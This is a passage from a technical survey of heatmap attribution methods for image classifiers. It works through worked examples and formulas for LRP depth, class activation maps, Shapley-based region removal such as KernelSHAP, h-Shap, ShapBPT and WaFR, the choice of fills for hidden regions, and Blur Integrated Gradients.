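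In *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016) use this limitation to control the heatmap's resolution. They apply the network's weights to trace relevance back to a chosen layer, then spread it evenly from there down to the pixels. Stopping at a late convolutional layer gives a coarse map, and continuing to the input gives a fine one. Stopping at a fully connected layer gives a uniform map, because its units have no positions.

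For Fisher vectors, they traced relevance further down than before, to the individual dimensions of each descriptor. Each entry that measures a deviation depends on only one of these dimensions if the membership $\gamma_k(l)$, which depends on all of them, is held fixed. The rule does this, so it can divide a descriptor's relevance among its dimensions. The classifier had compressed the 128 SIFT numbers to 80 by a linear projection, and the basic rule can pass relevance back through this step too. Each SIFT number belongs to one of 16 cells, so the program can spread a cell's relevance over that cell alone. For a descriptor of 36 by 36 pixels, it then spreads relevance over areas of 81 pixels instead of 1,296.

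In a photograph of a chair, the finer map showed that the Fisher vector classifier relied mostly on the chair itself, which was hard to tell from the coarse map. In a photograph of a dog in the snow, the classifier responded to the dog's eyes and to black pebbles that resembled eyes, while a deep network responded to a face-like arrangement of two eyes above a nose. Similar maps showed that the Fisher vector classifier used a copyright tag to recognise horses.

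A coarse map can't separate an eye from the fur around it if both lie in the same receptive field, while a fine map doesn't show how much each feature contributed. In a deep layer, each relevance value belongs to a feature map as well as a position, so the contributions of different features can be compared. Tracing the score back to the pixels adds these contributions together. A dark pixel may have counted as part of both an eye and a face, and its total doesn't show how much came from each. The fine map also depends on more layers, and therefore on more choices of propagation rule.

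### Combining maps from several layers

Class activation maps are more direct than LRP. They weight the feature maps of a chosen layer by their importance to the class and add them up. Grad-CAM, a widely used version, gives each feature map a single weight, which is the gradient of the class score averaged over all positions in the map. This can work in the last convolutional layer, but an early feature map may respond to edges everywhere. In a photo of a cat on a carpet, a single weight would then highlight the carpet's edges as much as the cat's.

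Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, give every position its own weight. If $A_{k,p}$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $p$, the map is

$$M_p=\operatorname{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_k \operatorname{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A_{k,p}}\right)A_{k,p}\right).$$

LayerCAM counts an edge only where strengthening it would raise the class score. It computes a map this way for each of several layers and merges them, so that the deep maps locate the object and the shallow ones add detail. The formula discards negative gradients, so the maps can't show evidence against a class. Their values also don't add up to the class score.

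*CG-Fusion CAM* (2024) found that, on inspection images, LayerCAM's separate weights broke single damage sites into several pieces and its shallow maps showed large sites too faintly. *Region-CAM* (2025) reports a top-1 localisation accuracy of 51.7 percent on ImageNet, 4.5 percent better than LayerCAM. These criticisms concern how well a map outlines an object. A map that covers a whole woodpecker may score better on such a test than one that marks only the head, even if the classifier used only the head.

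In *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks through Attribution-Based Input Sampling and Block-Wise Feature Aggregation*, Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues (2020) describe SISE, a method that combines the feature maps from the end of each convolutional block, just before the network reduces their resolution. They chose these layers because, in an earlier experiment, removing single layers from a residual network did serious damage only where the resolution changed.

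SISE keeps the feature maps whose average gradient for the class is positive, enlarges them to the size of the image and rescales their values to between 0 and 1. It then uses each one as a mask $m$. The program multiplies the image $I$ by the mask, runs the classifier, and records the resulting confidence $\Psi$. The map for a block is the average over its masks:

$$V(p)=\operatorname{mean}_m\left[\Psi(I\odot m)\,\frac{m(p)}{\sum_q m(q)}\right].$$

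A pixel gets a high value if the masks that show it produce high confidence. Dividing by the mask's total prevents large masks from giving background pixels high values merely because they show most of the picture.

Finally, SISE merges the block maps, starting with the shallowest two. It adds them and keeps the sum only where the deeper map exceeds an automatically chosen threshold, then merges the result with the next block's map in the same way. In a ResNet-50, the five blocks have 3,904 feature maps, of which about 1,900 pass the gradient test. One explanation takes 9.2 seconds. RISE, which uses about 8,000 random masks, takes 26 seconds, and Grad-CAM takes 0.02 seconds.

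The merged map does not divide the score among the pixels. Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.6 in a shallow map and 0.8 in a deep one. Its merged value is 1.4 if 0.8 passes the threshold and 0 otherwise, but neither number is the pixel's share of the score. Merging also removes every pixel outside the deepest map's bright area, however high its values in the shallower maps.

Adding relevances from different layers isn't valid, even if LRP is used in every layer. In the example with the ear and the eye, the hidden units have relevances of 8 and −2, and the inputs have 3 and 3. Each pair adds up to the score of 6, so adding both pairs gives 12, which counts the same evidence twice. Scale channels, however, run side by side, so when a network averages their scores, their contributions add up to the class score.

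### Which pixels a deep unit used

Placing a deep unit's relevance in the image requires knowing which pixels affected the unit. Its theoretical receptive field is a poor guide, because pixels near the edge have few paths to the unit. In a one-dimensional case of Luo and colleagues' analysis, with ten layers of kernels two pixels wide, the receptive field covers 11 pixels. The numbers of paths are binomial coefficients, so the middle pixel has 252 paths to the unit, while each end pixel has only one.

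As a network gets deeper, the effective field grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to it. The share of the field that matters therefore shrinks. Reducing the resolution between layers enlarges the effective field, and skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, make it smaller. (The terms vary. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses "effective receptive field" for the whole area that could possibly influence a unit, which Luo and colleagues call the theoretical field.)

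In the earlier example of twenty 3-by-3 layers, with equal weights and no nonlinearities, about 92 percent of the influence comes from a central square 15 pixels wide. A method that spreads relevance evenly over the full 41 by 41 pixels would give that square only 13 percent of the relevance.

The Gaussian shape is an average, and a unit's response to one particular photograph may depend on an off-centre ear. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, therefore compute the field separately for each image. They treat all the feature values at one position of a layer as a single vector and pair it with a map of the pixels that produced it. If position $i$ in the layer below adds the vector $\hat v_{i\to j}$ to the vector $v_j$, its sharing ratio is

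$$\mu_{i\to j}=\frac{\langle \hat v_{i\to j},\,v_j\rangle}{\lVert v_j\rVert^2}\,.$$

The ratios for one vector add up to 1. If an ear adds (2, 0) and an eye adds (0, 1), the vector is (2, 1) and the ratios are 0.8 and 0.2. The pixel map of $v_j$ is the sum of the maps from the layer below, weighted by these ratios. At the bottom, each pixel's map contains just that pixel. Repeating this sum layer by layer gives every deep vector its own pixel map.

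A part can change the vector substantially and still have a ratio of 0. If the ear adds (3, −1) and the eye adds (−1, 2), the vector is again (2, 1), but the ear's ratio is 1 and the eye's is 0.

To explain a class score, Kim and colleagues weight the deepest maps by how much more each vector supports that class than the average class, and set negative weights to zero. The final map therefore shows only positive evidence and isn't complete. This step uses gradients, although Kim and colleagues present the sharing ratios as an alternative to gradient-based methods. They produce maps of 7 by 7, 28 by 28 and 224 by 224 cells, and the 28 by 28 maps scored best in their fidelity test.

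### Why enlarging a deep map can mislead

Most class activation methods skip this tracing and stretch the deep map over the photograph. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, each cell of a 7 by 7 map is 32 pixels wide. Stretching is accurate only if the evidence for each cell lies directly under it. If a cell over the carpet responds to a cat's ear 40 pixels away, the enlarged map highlights the carpet. Sattarzadeh and colleagues mention such distortions and designed SISE's merging step partly to correct them. But the threshold applies to the enlarged deep map, so the correction can't restore an ear outside that map's bright area.

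Even a correctly placed cell is too coarse for small regions. An eye of 10 by 10 pixels fills about a tenth of a cell, so spreading the cell's contribution evenly over its pixels gives the eye at most about a tenth of that contribution, even if the eye accounts for all of it. Enlarging the grid of cells by interpolation hides this coarseness, because it adds gradual transitions that the network never computed.

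The problem is worse in vision transformers. Self-attention mixes information from distant patches early, so a token's position may have little to do with where its evidence lies in the image, and the class token has no position. Position is an unreliable guide even to a single feature. Kim and colleagues examined transformer features found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each hidden vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. One feature, which they named "despair", was strongest at a patch of irrelevant background, but tracing it back highlighted spilled pills. Another responded to three round objects, to two dogs with a person, and to the digit 3 on a ball. When they inserted patches into a blank image, patches chosen by tracing generally restored a feature's activation faster than the patches where it was strongest.

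Layer normalisation and attention complicate tracing a score through a transformer. Layer normalisation rescales each token's vector by its mean and spread, so every feature depends on all the others, as in a Fisher vector. Attention multiplies information from the patches by weights that also depend on the image. According to *Playing the Network Backward*, both break conservation under the usual LRP rules. Some methods treat the attention weights and normalisation statistics as constants, while AttnLRP also passes relevance through the calculation of the attention weights.

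The two approaches can assign credit differently. Suppose an ear makes the class token attend to an eye, and information from the eye raises the score for "cat". With fixed attention, the eye gets all the credit for this step. Passing relevance through the attention weights can give the ear a share, because without the ear, the class token might not have attended to the eye.

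## Measuring contributions by removing regions

Removal methods hide part of the image, run the classifier again, and attribute the change in the class score to the hidden part. Unlike methods that trace a score backwards, they do not need access to the network's weights or a propagation rule for every type of layer. They therefore work for any classifier that accepts an image, even one that runs on another company's server. However, they require many runs, and the user must decide what to put in place of the hidden pixels and how to combine the results when regions depend on one another.

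### Hiding one region at a time

The simplest removal method is occlusion. It hides one region $Q$, usually a square, and records how far the class score falls:

$$\Delta(Q)=f_c(I)-f_c(I_{\setminus Q}),$$

where $I_{\setminus Q}$ is the image with other values in place of the pixels in $Q$. The program then restores the square and hides the next one. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, put the cost at $1+(L/w)^2$ runs for an image $L$ pixels wide and squares $w$ pixels wide. An image of 224 by 224 pixels needs 197 runs with squares of 16 pixels and 785 with squares of 8.

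Smaller squares don't always give a better map. A square much smaller than an eye hides only part of it, and the network may still recognise the rest. If the square is much larger than the eye, it also hides the surrounding fur, so the drop in the score doesn't show whether the eye or the fur mattered.

Prediction difference refines occlusion by replacing the hidden part with many different values and averaging the results. Seo and colleagues trace it to Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008). Ideally, the average would weight each replacement by its probability given the rest of the image, but nobody can calculate that probability for photographs. Zintgraf and colleagues (2017) approximated it from the surrounding pixels. For a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, their program measures the mean and variance of the colours in a frame two pixels wide around it, draws ten random fills from the matching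 normal distribution, and averages the ten class probabilities. It repeats this for a patch centred on every pixel, so an image of 256 by 256 pixels needs 655,360 runs of the classifier, which took 70 minutes on a graphics processor.

The multi-scale method by Seo and colleagues takes about 5 seconds instead, because it hides whole superpixels. It fills them with colours based on the edge of the image, on the assumption that the edge mostly shows background. The program divides the image into 256 small superpixels, takes the mean colour of each one that touches the border, and finds the largest cluster among these colours. It then gives each hidden pixel a random colour close to the centre of that cluster. A dog's tail that reaches the edge therefore has little influence on the fill.

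The program sets every negative drop in the class probability to zero before averaging the maps from its five segmentations. The final map therefore can't show evidence against a class, and its values don't add up to the score.

### When either of two regions is enough

Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a score of 1 if at least one eye is visible and 0 otherwise. When both eyes are visible, hiding either one leaves the score at 1 because the other still supports the class. Occlusion therefore attributes 0 to each eye, although the score depends entirely on them. Removing one region at a time misses the shared evidence here, whereas it counted shared evidence twice in the earlier example with a cat's head and body.

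Larger regions help only if one of them contains both eyes. In Seo and colleagues' method, removing a superpixel that covers the whole head would lower the classifier's score, while the maps from finer segmentations would show nothing at either eye. Averaging the maps would then leave a faint patch over the whole head.

The drop in probability can also understate a region's contribution when no region duplicates another. Suppose a classifier with two classes scores "cat" 8 points above "dog", which gives "cat" a probability of 99.97 percent. If hiding an ear reduces the lead to 6 points, the probability is still 99.75 percent. The ear accounts for a quarter of the lead, but a map of probability drops would barely show it.

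The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, avoids the error with the two eyes by testing each region in many contexts. Let $v(S)$ be the class score when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible. With $M$ regions, the contribution of region $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where the sum runs over every set $S$ that does not contain $i$. The bracket is the amount that region $i$ adds to the regions already visible. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the regions in $S$ appear before $i$. With two eyes there are two orders. The left eye adds 1 if it appears first and 0 if it appears second, so its contribution is one half, and so is that of the right eye.

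Teneggi and colleagues list four properties, and only this formula has all four. The contributions add up to the full change in the score. A region that never changes the score receives 0. Two regions with the same effect in every context receive the same amount, which is why each eye gets half the credit. If one classifier is the weighted average of two others, its contributions are the weighted average of theirs.

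Teneggi and colleagues extend the example to $k$ regions that are each sufficient, and each region receives $1/k$. In a blood smear with 20 infected cells, any one of which makes the smear positive, each infected cell contributes 0.05. If a smear has only one infected cell, that cell contributes 1. The infected cells in the two smears may look identical to the classifier. A small Shapley value alone therefore doesn't show whether the evidence is weak or the image contains plenty of the same evidence elsewhere.

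### Estimating Shapley values from samples

The exact formula uses the score for every set of regions, so $M$ regions require $2^M$ runs of the classifier. Ten regions require 1,024 runs, 20 require about a million, and 50 require about $10^{15}$. If the regions were the pixels of a 10 by 10 image and each run took one nanosecond, the calculation would take tens of trillions of years, as Teneggi and colleagues note.

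KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, runs the classifier on a sample of these sets only. It then looks for the contributions that best predict the observed scores through simple addition:

$$v(S)\approx\phi_0+\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i .$$

Since no such sum fits exactly when regions interact, the choice of weights for the errors determines the answer. KernelSHAP gives a set $S$ the weight

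$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)} .$$

Sets with very few regions or nearly all of them get the highest weights, because they show the effect of a single region most clearly. The empty set and the full set get infinite weight, so the sum must match their scores exactly. If the sample includes every set, the fitted contributions are the Shapley values.

In the example of the two eyes, matching the full picture's score requires $\phi_1+\phi_2=1$. Each eye alone also scores 1, so the fit minimises $(1-\phi_1)^2+(1-\phi_2)^2$ under this condition, which gives each eye a contribution of one half. The fit misses both single-eye scores by one half, and no additive formula that matches the full picture could fit those scores better.

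KernelSHAP's fit forces the contributions to add up to the right total even if the sample is far too small, so completeness doesn't show that the method has used enough runs. Prabhakaran and colleagues varied the number of sampled sets for MorphoSHAP from 32 to 4,096, and their two quality scores stopped changing at 256. However, both scores depend only on how the method ranks the shapes, so the sizes of the contributions may need a larger sample. A more direct check is to repeat the estimate with a different random sample and compare the contributions.

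### Using a tree to save runs

With a tree of nested regions, a program can examine large regions first, then use most of its classifier runs inside the ones that matter to the decision. Each method of this kind needs fewer runs because it assumes something about how the regions jointly affect the classifier's output.

h-Shap, the quadtree method, assumes that every relevant region is sufficient by itself. Suppose the cat's eyes lie in different quadrants. At first, each of these two quadrants has a Shapley value of one half and the others have 0. h-Shap then examines the left eye's quadrant with the rest of the image hidden. The right eye no longer competes with the left, so the smaller quadrant around the left eye now receives the full 1.

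Finally, h-Shap discards these values and divides a total of 1 equally among the pixels in the regions it found. If the eyes are the same size, each receives one half, its exact Shapley value. Equal division is correct when any one relevant region is sufficient by itself, because the regions then can't differ in strength. In an ordinary photograph, an eye may add 2 points and an ear half a point, but the final map gives their pixels the same value.

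h-Shap's minimum region size also has to suit the evidence. In microscope images of malaria, the map broke down with regions of 5 by 5 pixels, because such a small piece of an infected cell was not enough for the network to recognise it. Larger regions blur the result. For a smallest region of $s$ pixels, Teneggi and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity between their map and the exact one is at least $1/\sqrt s$. At 16 pixels this guarantees only 0.25, although the actual similarity may be much higher.

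ShapBPT does not need single regions to be sufficient. It calculates Owen values, a version of the Shapley value for regions that belong to groups. In the recursion that Rashid and colleagues derive, every region $T$ of the tree splits into two parts, $T_1$ and $T_2$, and $Q$ is the set of visible pixels elsewhere in the image. For a pixel $i$ in $T_1$,

$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1).$$

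While the program examines $T_1$, the other part is either completely visible or completely hidden. When a region has no further parts, each of its pixels receives $[v(Q\cup T)-v(Q)]/|T|$, an equal share of what the region adds. If an image consists of a head and a body, the head's contribution is the average of its effect with the body visible and its effect with the body hidden. With the scores used earlier, this average is $(3+2)/2 = 2.5$, which equals the Shapley value.

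ShapBPT needs fewer runs because it never tests some combinations of regions. Rashid and colleagues give an example with six players in three groups, {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}. Player 1's Shapley value takes 32 comparisons, but its Owen value takes 8 because players 3, 4 and 5 appear only together. The number of runs still roughly quadruples with each extra level of the tree, because each level doubles both the number of regions and the number of surroundings in which the program has to test each one.

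With more than two regions, the grouping can change the contributions. Take a smear with three infected cells, any one of which makes it positive, and a tree that first separates cell C from A and B:

| Rule | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide one cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Owen value, with A and B in one group | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

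The two groups are equally sufficient, so each receives one half, and A and B split their group's half equally. Cell C gets twice as much as A only because of its position in the tree, which ShapBPT builds without using the classifier. Two different trees can therefore give different contributions even if both calculations are exact.

ShapBPT also treats all pixels within an unsplit region as equally important. Rashid and colleagues argue that areas of similar colour and coherent shape very probably have similar Shapley values. This seems reasonable for a blue sky, but less so for a white dog, whose muzzle probably matters more than its flank. More runs can separate the muzzle from the flank if the program uses them to split that region. The program always splits the region with the largest total contribution, so it doesn't split a carpet that counts strongly against "dog", or a region whose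 positive and negative parts cancel out.

### Searching an image of a billion pixels

Removing regions from scanned microscope slides takes an extreme amount of computation. The lymph node slides that Danese and colleagues used measure between 26,880 and 110,848 pixels per side, with up to 5.5 billion pixels each, and a tumour may occupy a tiny part of a slide. Their method, Wavelet Find-and-Refine (WaFR), combines occlusion with a quadtree.

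WaFR starts with a 4 by 4 grid and hides each of the 16 squares once. It then divides every square whose effect exceeds a quarter of the largest effect at that level, hides the four parts one at a time, and repeats this down to the smallest size. If at most $k$ squares pass the threshold at each of $\ell$ levels, the search takes at most $17+4k\ell$ runs. In an image 8,192 pixels wide, it takes eight divisions to reach squares 8 pixels wide. If one square passes at every level, the search takes 49 runs, while plain occlusion with squares of that size would take more than a million.

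After the search, WaFR runs the classifier on 127 images in which random masks hide about half the patches in a 16 by 16 grid. A regression estimates each patch's effect from the resulting scores, and WaFR uses these estimates to rank the areas that the search left undivided. The regression also uses wavelets to describe effects that extend over several neighbouring patches. In artificial images with a single target, the whole procedure took about 168 classifier runs at a width of 256 pixels and between 188 and 222 at 8,192. On the slides, the median was 176 runs.

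For slides, the search ends at 224-pixel squares, the size of the patches the slide classifier uses. The classifier computes features for each patch and then combines them into one score. WaFR stores these features and recomputes only those of partly hidden patches, so a run takes much less computation than processing the slide again. On one slide, WaFR took 458 runs and 6.3 seconds, while h-Shap took 27,968 runs and 255 seconds.

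The search treats a square as unimportant if hiding it has little effect. Danese and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for redundant evidence and for distant regions that work together. If an image shows two tumours and either is enough for a positive result, hiding one changes nothing. The search's threshold is relative to the largest effect at each level, so as long as some square has a slight effect, the search continues into it and may end at an irrelevant speck.

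The random masks partly compensate for this because some of them hide both tumours at once. If the score is 1 with at least one tumour visible and 0 otherwise, the average score is 1 when the left tumour is visible and 0.5 when it is hidden. An ordinary regression therefore gives the left tumour an effect of 0.5 and, by symmetry, gives the right tumour the same effect. WaFR's regression pulls small effects towards zero, which can reduce these estimates. It also locates the tumours only to within one patch of the 16 by 16 grid, which is 512 pixels wide in an image 8,192 pixels wide.

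Danese and colleagues tested images with up to 16 targets, and WaFR found at least 95 percent of them. But the classifier in this test added up the evidence from all the targets, so hiding any one of them always lowered the score. The result confirms that the search can follow several targets at once, but it does not show how often redundancy causes errors in practice.

WaFR's final map is a ranking. Small squares with positive effects come first, ordered by a formula that combines the effects of all the squares around a pixel and favours small ones. The values therefore show where to look first on a slide, but not how much each place contributed to the class score.

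### When shapes contain other shapes

The methods above compare regions that don't overlap. MorphoSHAP applies the Shapley formula to shapes that can lie inside one another, and this changes what the contributions mean. If $m_S$ marks every pixel that belongs to at least one shape in the set $S$, $m_{\mathrm{all}}$ marks the pixels of all the chosen shapes together, and $I_0$ is a uniform grey image, the program shows the classifier

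$$I_S=(1-m_{\mathrm{all}})\odot I+m_S\odot I+(m_{\mathrm{all}}-m_S)\odot I_0 ,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The background stays visible, the shapes in $S$ keep their pixels, and the rest turns grey. The starting value is therefore the score for the background with grey shapes in it. KernelSHAP then estimates the contributions from a sample of such images.

Because a set shows the union of its shapes, showing a large shape also shows every smaller shape inside it. Take the dark eye with a bright reflection from the small image used earlier, where the eye is a square of nine pixels and the reflection is its central pixel. Suppose the classifier gives a score of 1 whenever the reflection is visible and 0 otherwise, so the dark ring around it is irrelevant:

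| Set of shapes | Visible part of the eye | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 0 |
| Reflection | reflection | 1 |
| Eye | ring and reflection | 1 |
| Eye and reflection | ring and reflection | 1 |

These are the same four scores as for the two eyes of the cat. The reflection adds 1 if it is shown first and nothing if the eye is already visible. The eye also adds 1 if it is shown first, because showing it also shows the reflection. Each shape therefore contributes one half, although all the evidence is in the reflection.

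To draw its heatmap, MorphoSHAP gives each pixel the sum of the contributions of all the shapes that contain it. The reflection gets one half from each shape, or 1 in total. Each pixel in the ring gets one half, although changing the ring would never change the score. Dividing each contribution by the number of pixels in its shape would make the map add up to 1, but the ring would still receive 8/18, or 44 percent, of the total.

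If only the ring matters, the eye has a contribution of 1 and the reflection 0. The heatmap then shows a value of 1 everywhere in the eye, including the reflection. The list of contributions is more informative than the map here because it shows that the reflection adds nothing.

Deeper nesting makes the first effect look like a smooth gradient. If five shapes enclose one another and only the innermost matters, each has a contribution of one fifth, and the map rises from 0.2 at the rim to 1 in the centre. A reader could easily conclude that the surroundings provide weaker evidence. Using non-overlapping rings as regions would remove the problem. The reflection would then receive 1 and the dark ring 0, although a ring is harder to name than an "S2 circle".

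How often this occurs depends on how MorphoSHAP applies its 50 percent limit on overlap. Prabhakaran and colleagues don't say whether the program starts with the smallest shapes or the largest. If it starts with the smallest and measures overlap as a share of the new shape, it keeps the eye, since the reflection covers only a ninth of it. If it starts with the largest, it removes the reflection, which lies entirely within the eye. No nested shapes would then remain, and the program couldn't separate the reflection from the ring.

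### Fitting a map to many partial images

Soft Local Completeness (SLOC) doesn't require dividing the image into objects or shapes. Even a map with the same value at every pixel satisfies completeness after rescaling, so Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues, in *Soft Local Completeness*, ask for completeness in many partial images at once. When only some pixels are visible, the map values of those pixels should add up to the classifier's response, which is the class probability for the partial image minus that for a black image.

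In one example, a classifier gives a photograph of an owl a probability of 0.8 for "great grey owl". Three other versions hide different areas around the owl, and the probability stays at 0.8. If no map value is negative, the hidden areas must have a value of zero, and the whole 0.8 belongs to the central stripe that is visible in all four versions. These four results don't show where in the stripe the evidence lies, so the map spreads the 0.8 evenly across it.

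For real photographs, the program creates many random masks that hide square patches. Let $a$ be the map, $r(m)$ the response to the image under mask $m$, $a\cdot m$ the sum of the map over the visible pixels, and $|m|$ their number. With $N$ masks, SLOC minimises

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_m\frac{\big(r(m)-a\cdot m\big)^2}{|m|}+\lambda_1\sum_i|a_i|+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(a).$$

The difference in the brackets is the completeness gap. The second term favours maps with many zeros, and TV, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, favours smooth maps. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight these two terms.

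Dividing by $|m|$ lets a single mask's update, with a step size of 1, close the gap between the response and the sum of the visible map values. For example, if a mask shows 100 pixels whose map values add up to 0.5 and the response is 0.8, the update adds 0.003 to each visible pixel, which raises the sum to 0.8. With many masks, the updates conflict, and the program searches for a compromise over 500 steps. The classifier runs only once for each mask, before the fitting starts.

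Sometimes no set of values can match every response. If a picture consists of two equally large eyes, either of which is sufficient, each eye's value should be 1, but the two values should also sum to 1. Without the preferences for zeros and smoothness, and with one mask for each eye and one that shows both, the best compromise is 0.75 per eye. SLOC gives both eyes credit, but its total of 1.5 exceeds the response of 1. KernelSHAP fits a similar sum but requires the correct total, so each eye gets 0.5. Weiss Haddad and colleagues say that their procedure doesn't guarantee completeness.

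SLOC's map can be finer than any single patch because the random patches overlap in many ways. However, the preference for smoothness can spread an eye's contribution over the fur next to it. The values are shares of a probability, so a large lead causes the same problem here as it did for the ear in the earlier example.

### What to put in place of a region

A neural network can't process a missing region, so every removal method fills the region with something else. The classifier then responds to the replacement as well as to the loss of the original content. For example, if a grey square covering a cat's face resembles a computer monitor, the score for "monitor" may rise although nothing in the original photograph supports it.

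Filling a region with a uniform colour also creates a new outline. If the region follows an object's border, the fill removes the object's texture and colour but leaves its silhouette. For example, a grey octagon on a pole is still recognisable as a stop sign. Methods that draw accurate borders, such as ShapBPT and MorphoSHAP, are especially prone to this and may underestimate the contribution of regions whose outline is the evidence. A square covering the sign and some of its surroundings would remove the outline but also hide other evidence.

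Prabhakaran and colleagues compared six fills on ordinary photographs and satellite images. As they removed shapes in order of importance, the average score was lowest with white (0.19), blur (0.19) and noise (0.20), higher with grey (0.24) and the image's mean colour (0.25), and highest with black (0.34). They attribute the result for black to unnatural-looking satellite images. One possible reason is that a black patch resembles deep water seen from above, which is a class in that dataset. The comparison can't show which fill gives the most faithful contributions, because they used each fill both to calculate the contributions and to test them.

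Blurring avoids sharp colour contrasts but leaves part of the evidence in place. WaFR divides the image into a 16 by 16 grid of blocks and replaces hidden pixels with the mean colour of their block. In an image 8,192 pixels wide, this removes detail finer than 512 pixels and keeps the broad distribution of colours. The difference in the score measures how much the detail in a region contributes. If a classifier recognises the sky by its colour, hiding the sky has almost no effect. On photographs of industrial defects, Danese and colleagues found that the search needed an average of 98 runs with block means and 143 with grey. This makes sense, since a scratch is fine detail and the colour of the product isn't evidence of damage.

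Filling regions with colours from the border can also miss an effect, because the fill may resemble what it replaces. In the photograph of two dogs on grass, Seo and colleagues found that hiding the grass had little effect on the probability of "Samoyed". But if the border is mostly grass, their fill is green as well, so the test shows that the blades of grass were unimportant but doesn't measure the effect of the green colour. Conversely, replacing a dog with the colour of grass enlarges the lawn, which may raise the score for "cow". Zintgraf and colleagues draw their fill from the frame around each patch, which can hide the importance of patches inside objects. For example, a patch in the middle of a black nose gets a black fill and appears irrelevant.

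h-Shap uses the average of the training images. Teneggi and colleagues argue that the fill hardly matters under their assumption, because a visible infected cell makes the smear positive whatever surrounds it. The fill only has to be free of infected cells itself. Where the evidence is less clear-cut, they recommend fills that depend on the visible part of the image.

A generative network could supply such fills by painting plausible content into the gap, so that the picture looks natural, with no silhouette or strange colour. But if the gap covers one eye of a cat, the network will probably paint another eye. The score then barely changes and the eye's contribution is close to zero, even if the classifier relies on nothing else. With generated fills, a contribution measures what a region adds beyond what its surroundings suggest. It also depends on the generator's training images, since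 a generator trained mostly on pictures of birds on branches may fill a gap above an empty branch with a bird.

Each fill preserves or adds different evidence, so a contribution that stays similar with grey, blurred and generated fills is more credible than one that appears with only one fill. Weiss Haddad and colleagues use a black fill and report the same trends with other baselines, but similar average results don't guarantee similar maps for a particular photograph.

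Slide classifiers are a rare case in which a region can actually be removed, because they combine a variable number of patches and use a filter to skip those without tissue. When WaFR hides a patch completely, the filter usually rejects it, and the classifier computes the score from the remaining patches. Danese and colleagues therefore obtained identical maps of the slides whether they filled hidden regions with block means or with grey.

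## Splitting a score by scale

When a region is filled with block means, the drop in the score depends on both the size and the location of the structures in it. Some methods use this to estimate how much of a "cat" score comes from fine structures, such as fur, and how much from coarse ones, such as the outline of the whole animal. Scale here means blur width or wavelet level, not the area of a region as in MorphoSHAP's size classes. Unlike scale-channel networks, these methods explain existing classifiers.

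### Integrated gradients

One of them builds on integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in their paper on attribution axioms. The gradient of a class score with respect to a pixel is the change in the score per unit of change in that pixel. This gradient can be zero even when the pixel contributes to the score. Suppose a score equals a pixel's brightness up to 1 and then stays at 1. If the pixel has a brightness of 2, the gradient is zero because a slight change in brightness doesn't change the score, yet the whole score of 1 comes from this pixel.

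Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient over a series of images between the baseline $I_0$ and the image $I$:

$$a_k=(I_k-I_{0,k})\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial I_k}\big(I_0+\alpha(I-I_0)\big)\,d\alpha .$$

With a black baseline, the image fades in as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. In the example, the gradient is 1 during the first half of the fade and 0 during the second. The average gradient is therefore one half, and multiplying it by the brightness of 2 gives a contribution of 1.

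By the chain rule, the contributions add up to the image's score minus the baseline's score. This holds for any smooth path between the two images, but the individual contributions depend on the path.

### From a blurred image to a sharp one

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, replace the fade with a path from a fully blurred image to the sharp one. They call the method Blur Integrated Gradients. If $L_p(t)$ is the value of pixel $p$ after a Gaussian blur of variance $t$, the contribution of the pixel is

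$$b_p=\int_{t=\infty}^{0}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial L_p}\,\frac{\partial L_p}{\partial t}\,dt .$$

The first factor is the classifier's gradient at the blurred image, and the second is the rate at which the pixel changes with blur. A program approximates the integral with a finite series of blur levels $0=t_0<t_1<\dots<t_s$:

$$b_p\approx\sum_{i=1}^{s}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial L_p}(t_i)\,\big[L_p(t_{i-1})-L_p(t_i)\big].$$

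The bracket is the difference between two blurred copies, which is SIFT's difference of Gaussians with the sign reversed. In terms of $t$, the diffusion equation is $\partial L/\partial t=\tfrac12\nabla^2L$, so the integral also equals

$$b_p=-\frac12\int_0^\infty\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial L_p}\,\nabla^2L_p\,dt .$$

(Xu and colleagues use a parameter equal to $2t$, which changes the factor to one quarter. Their printed sum also lacks the minus sign that comes from integrating towards less blur.)

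The Laplacian $\nabla^2L$ responds to edges and blobs of about the current blur width. A bright spot has a negative Laplacian, so it gets a positive contribution if more brightness there would raise the score. A clear sky, where SIFT finds no keypoint, can still receive a contribution at scales coarse enough for the blur to mix the sky with the ground.

The method uses a heavily blurred copy of the picture as its baseline instead of leaving the choice to the user, although Xu and colleagues describe it as needing no baseline. With enough blur, every pixel approaches the picture's average colour, provided the program mirrors the picture at its edges. If a classifier raises its "airplane" score for any mostly blue picture, it already does so for the blurred copy of one. That increase is part of the starting value, so no pixel receives credit for it.

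### What each band of blur contributes

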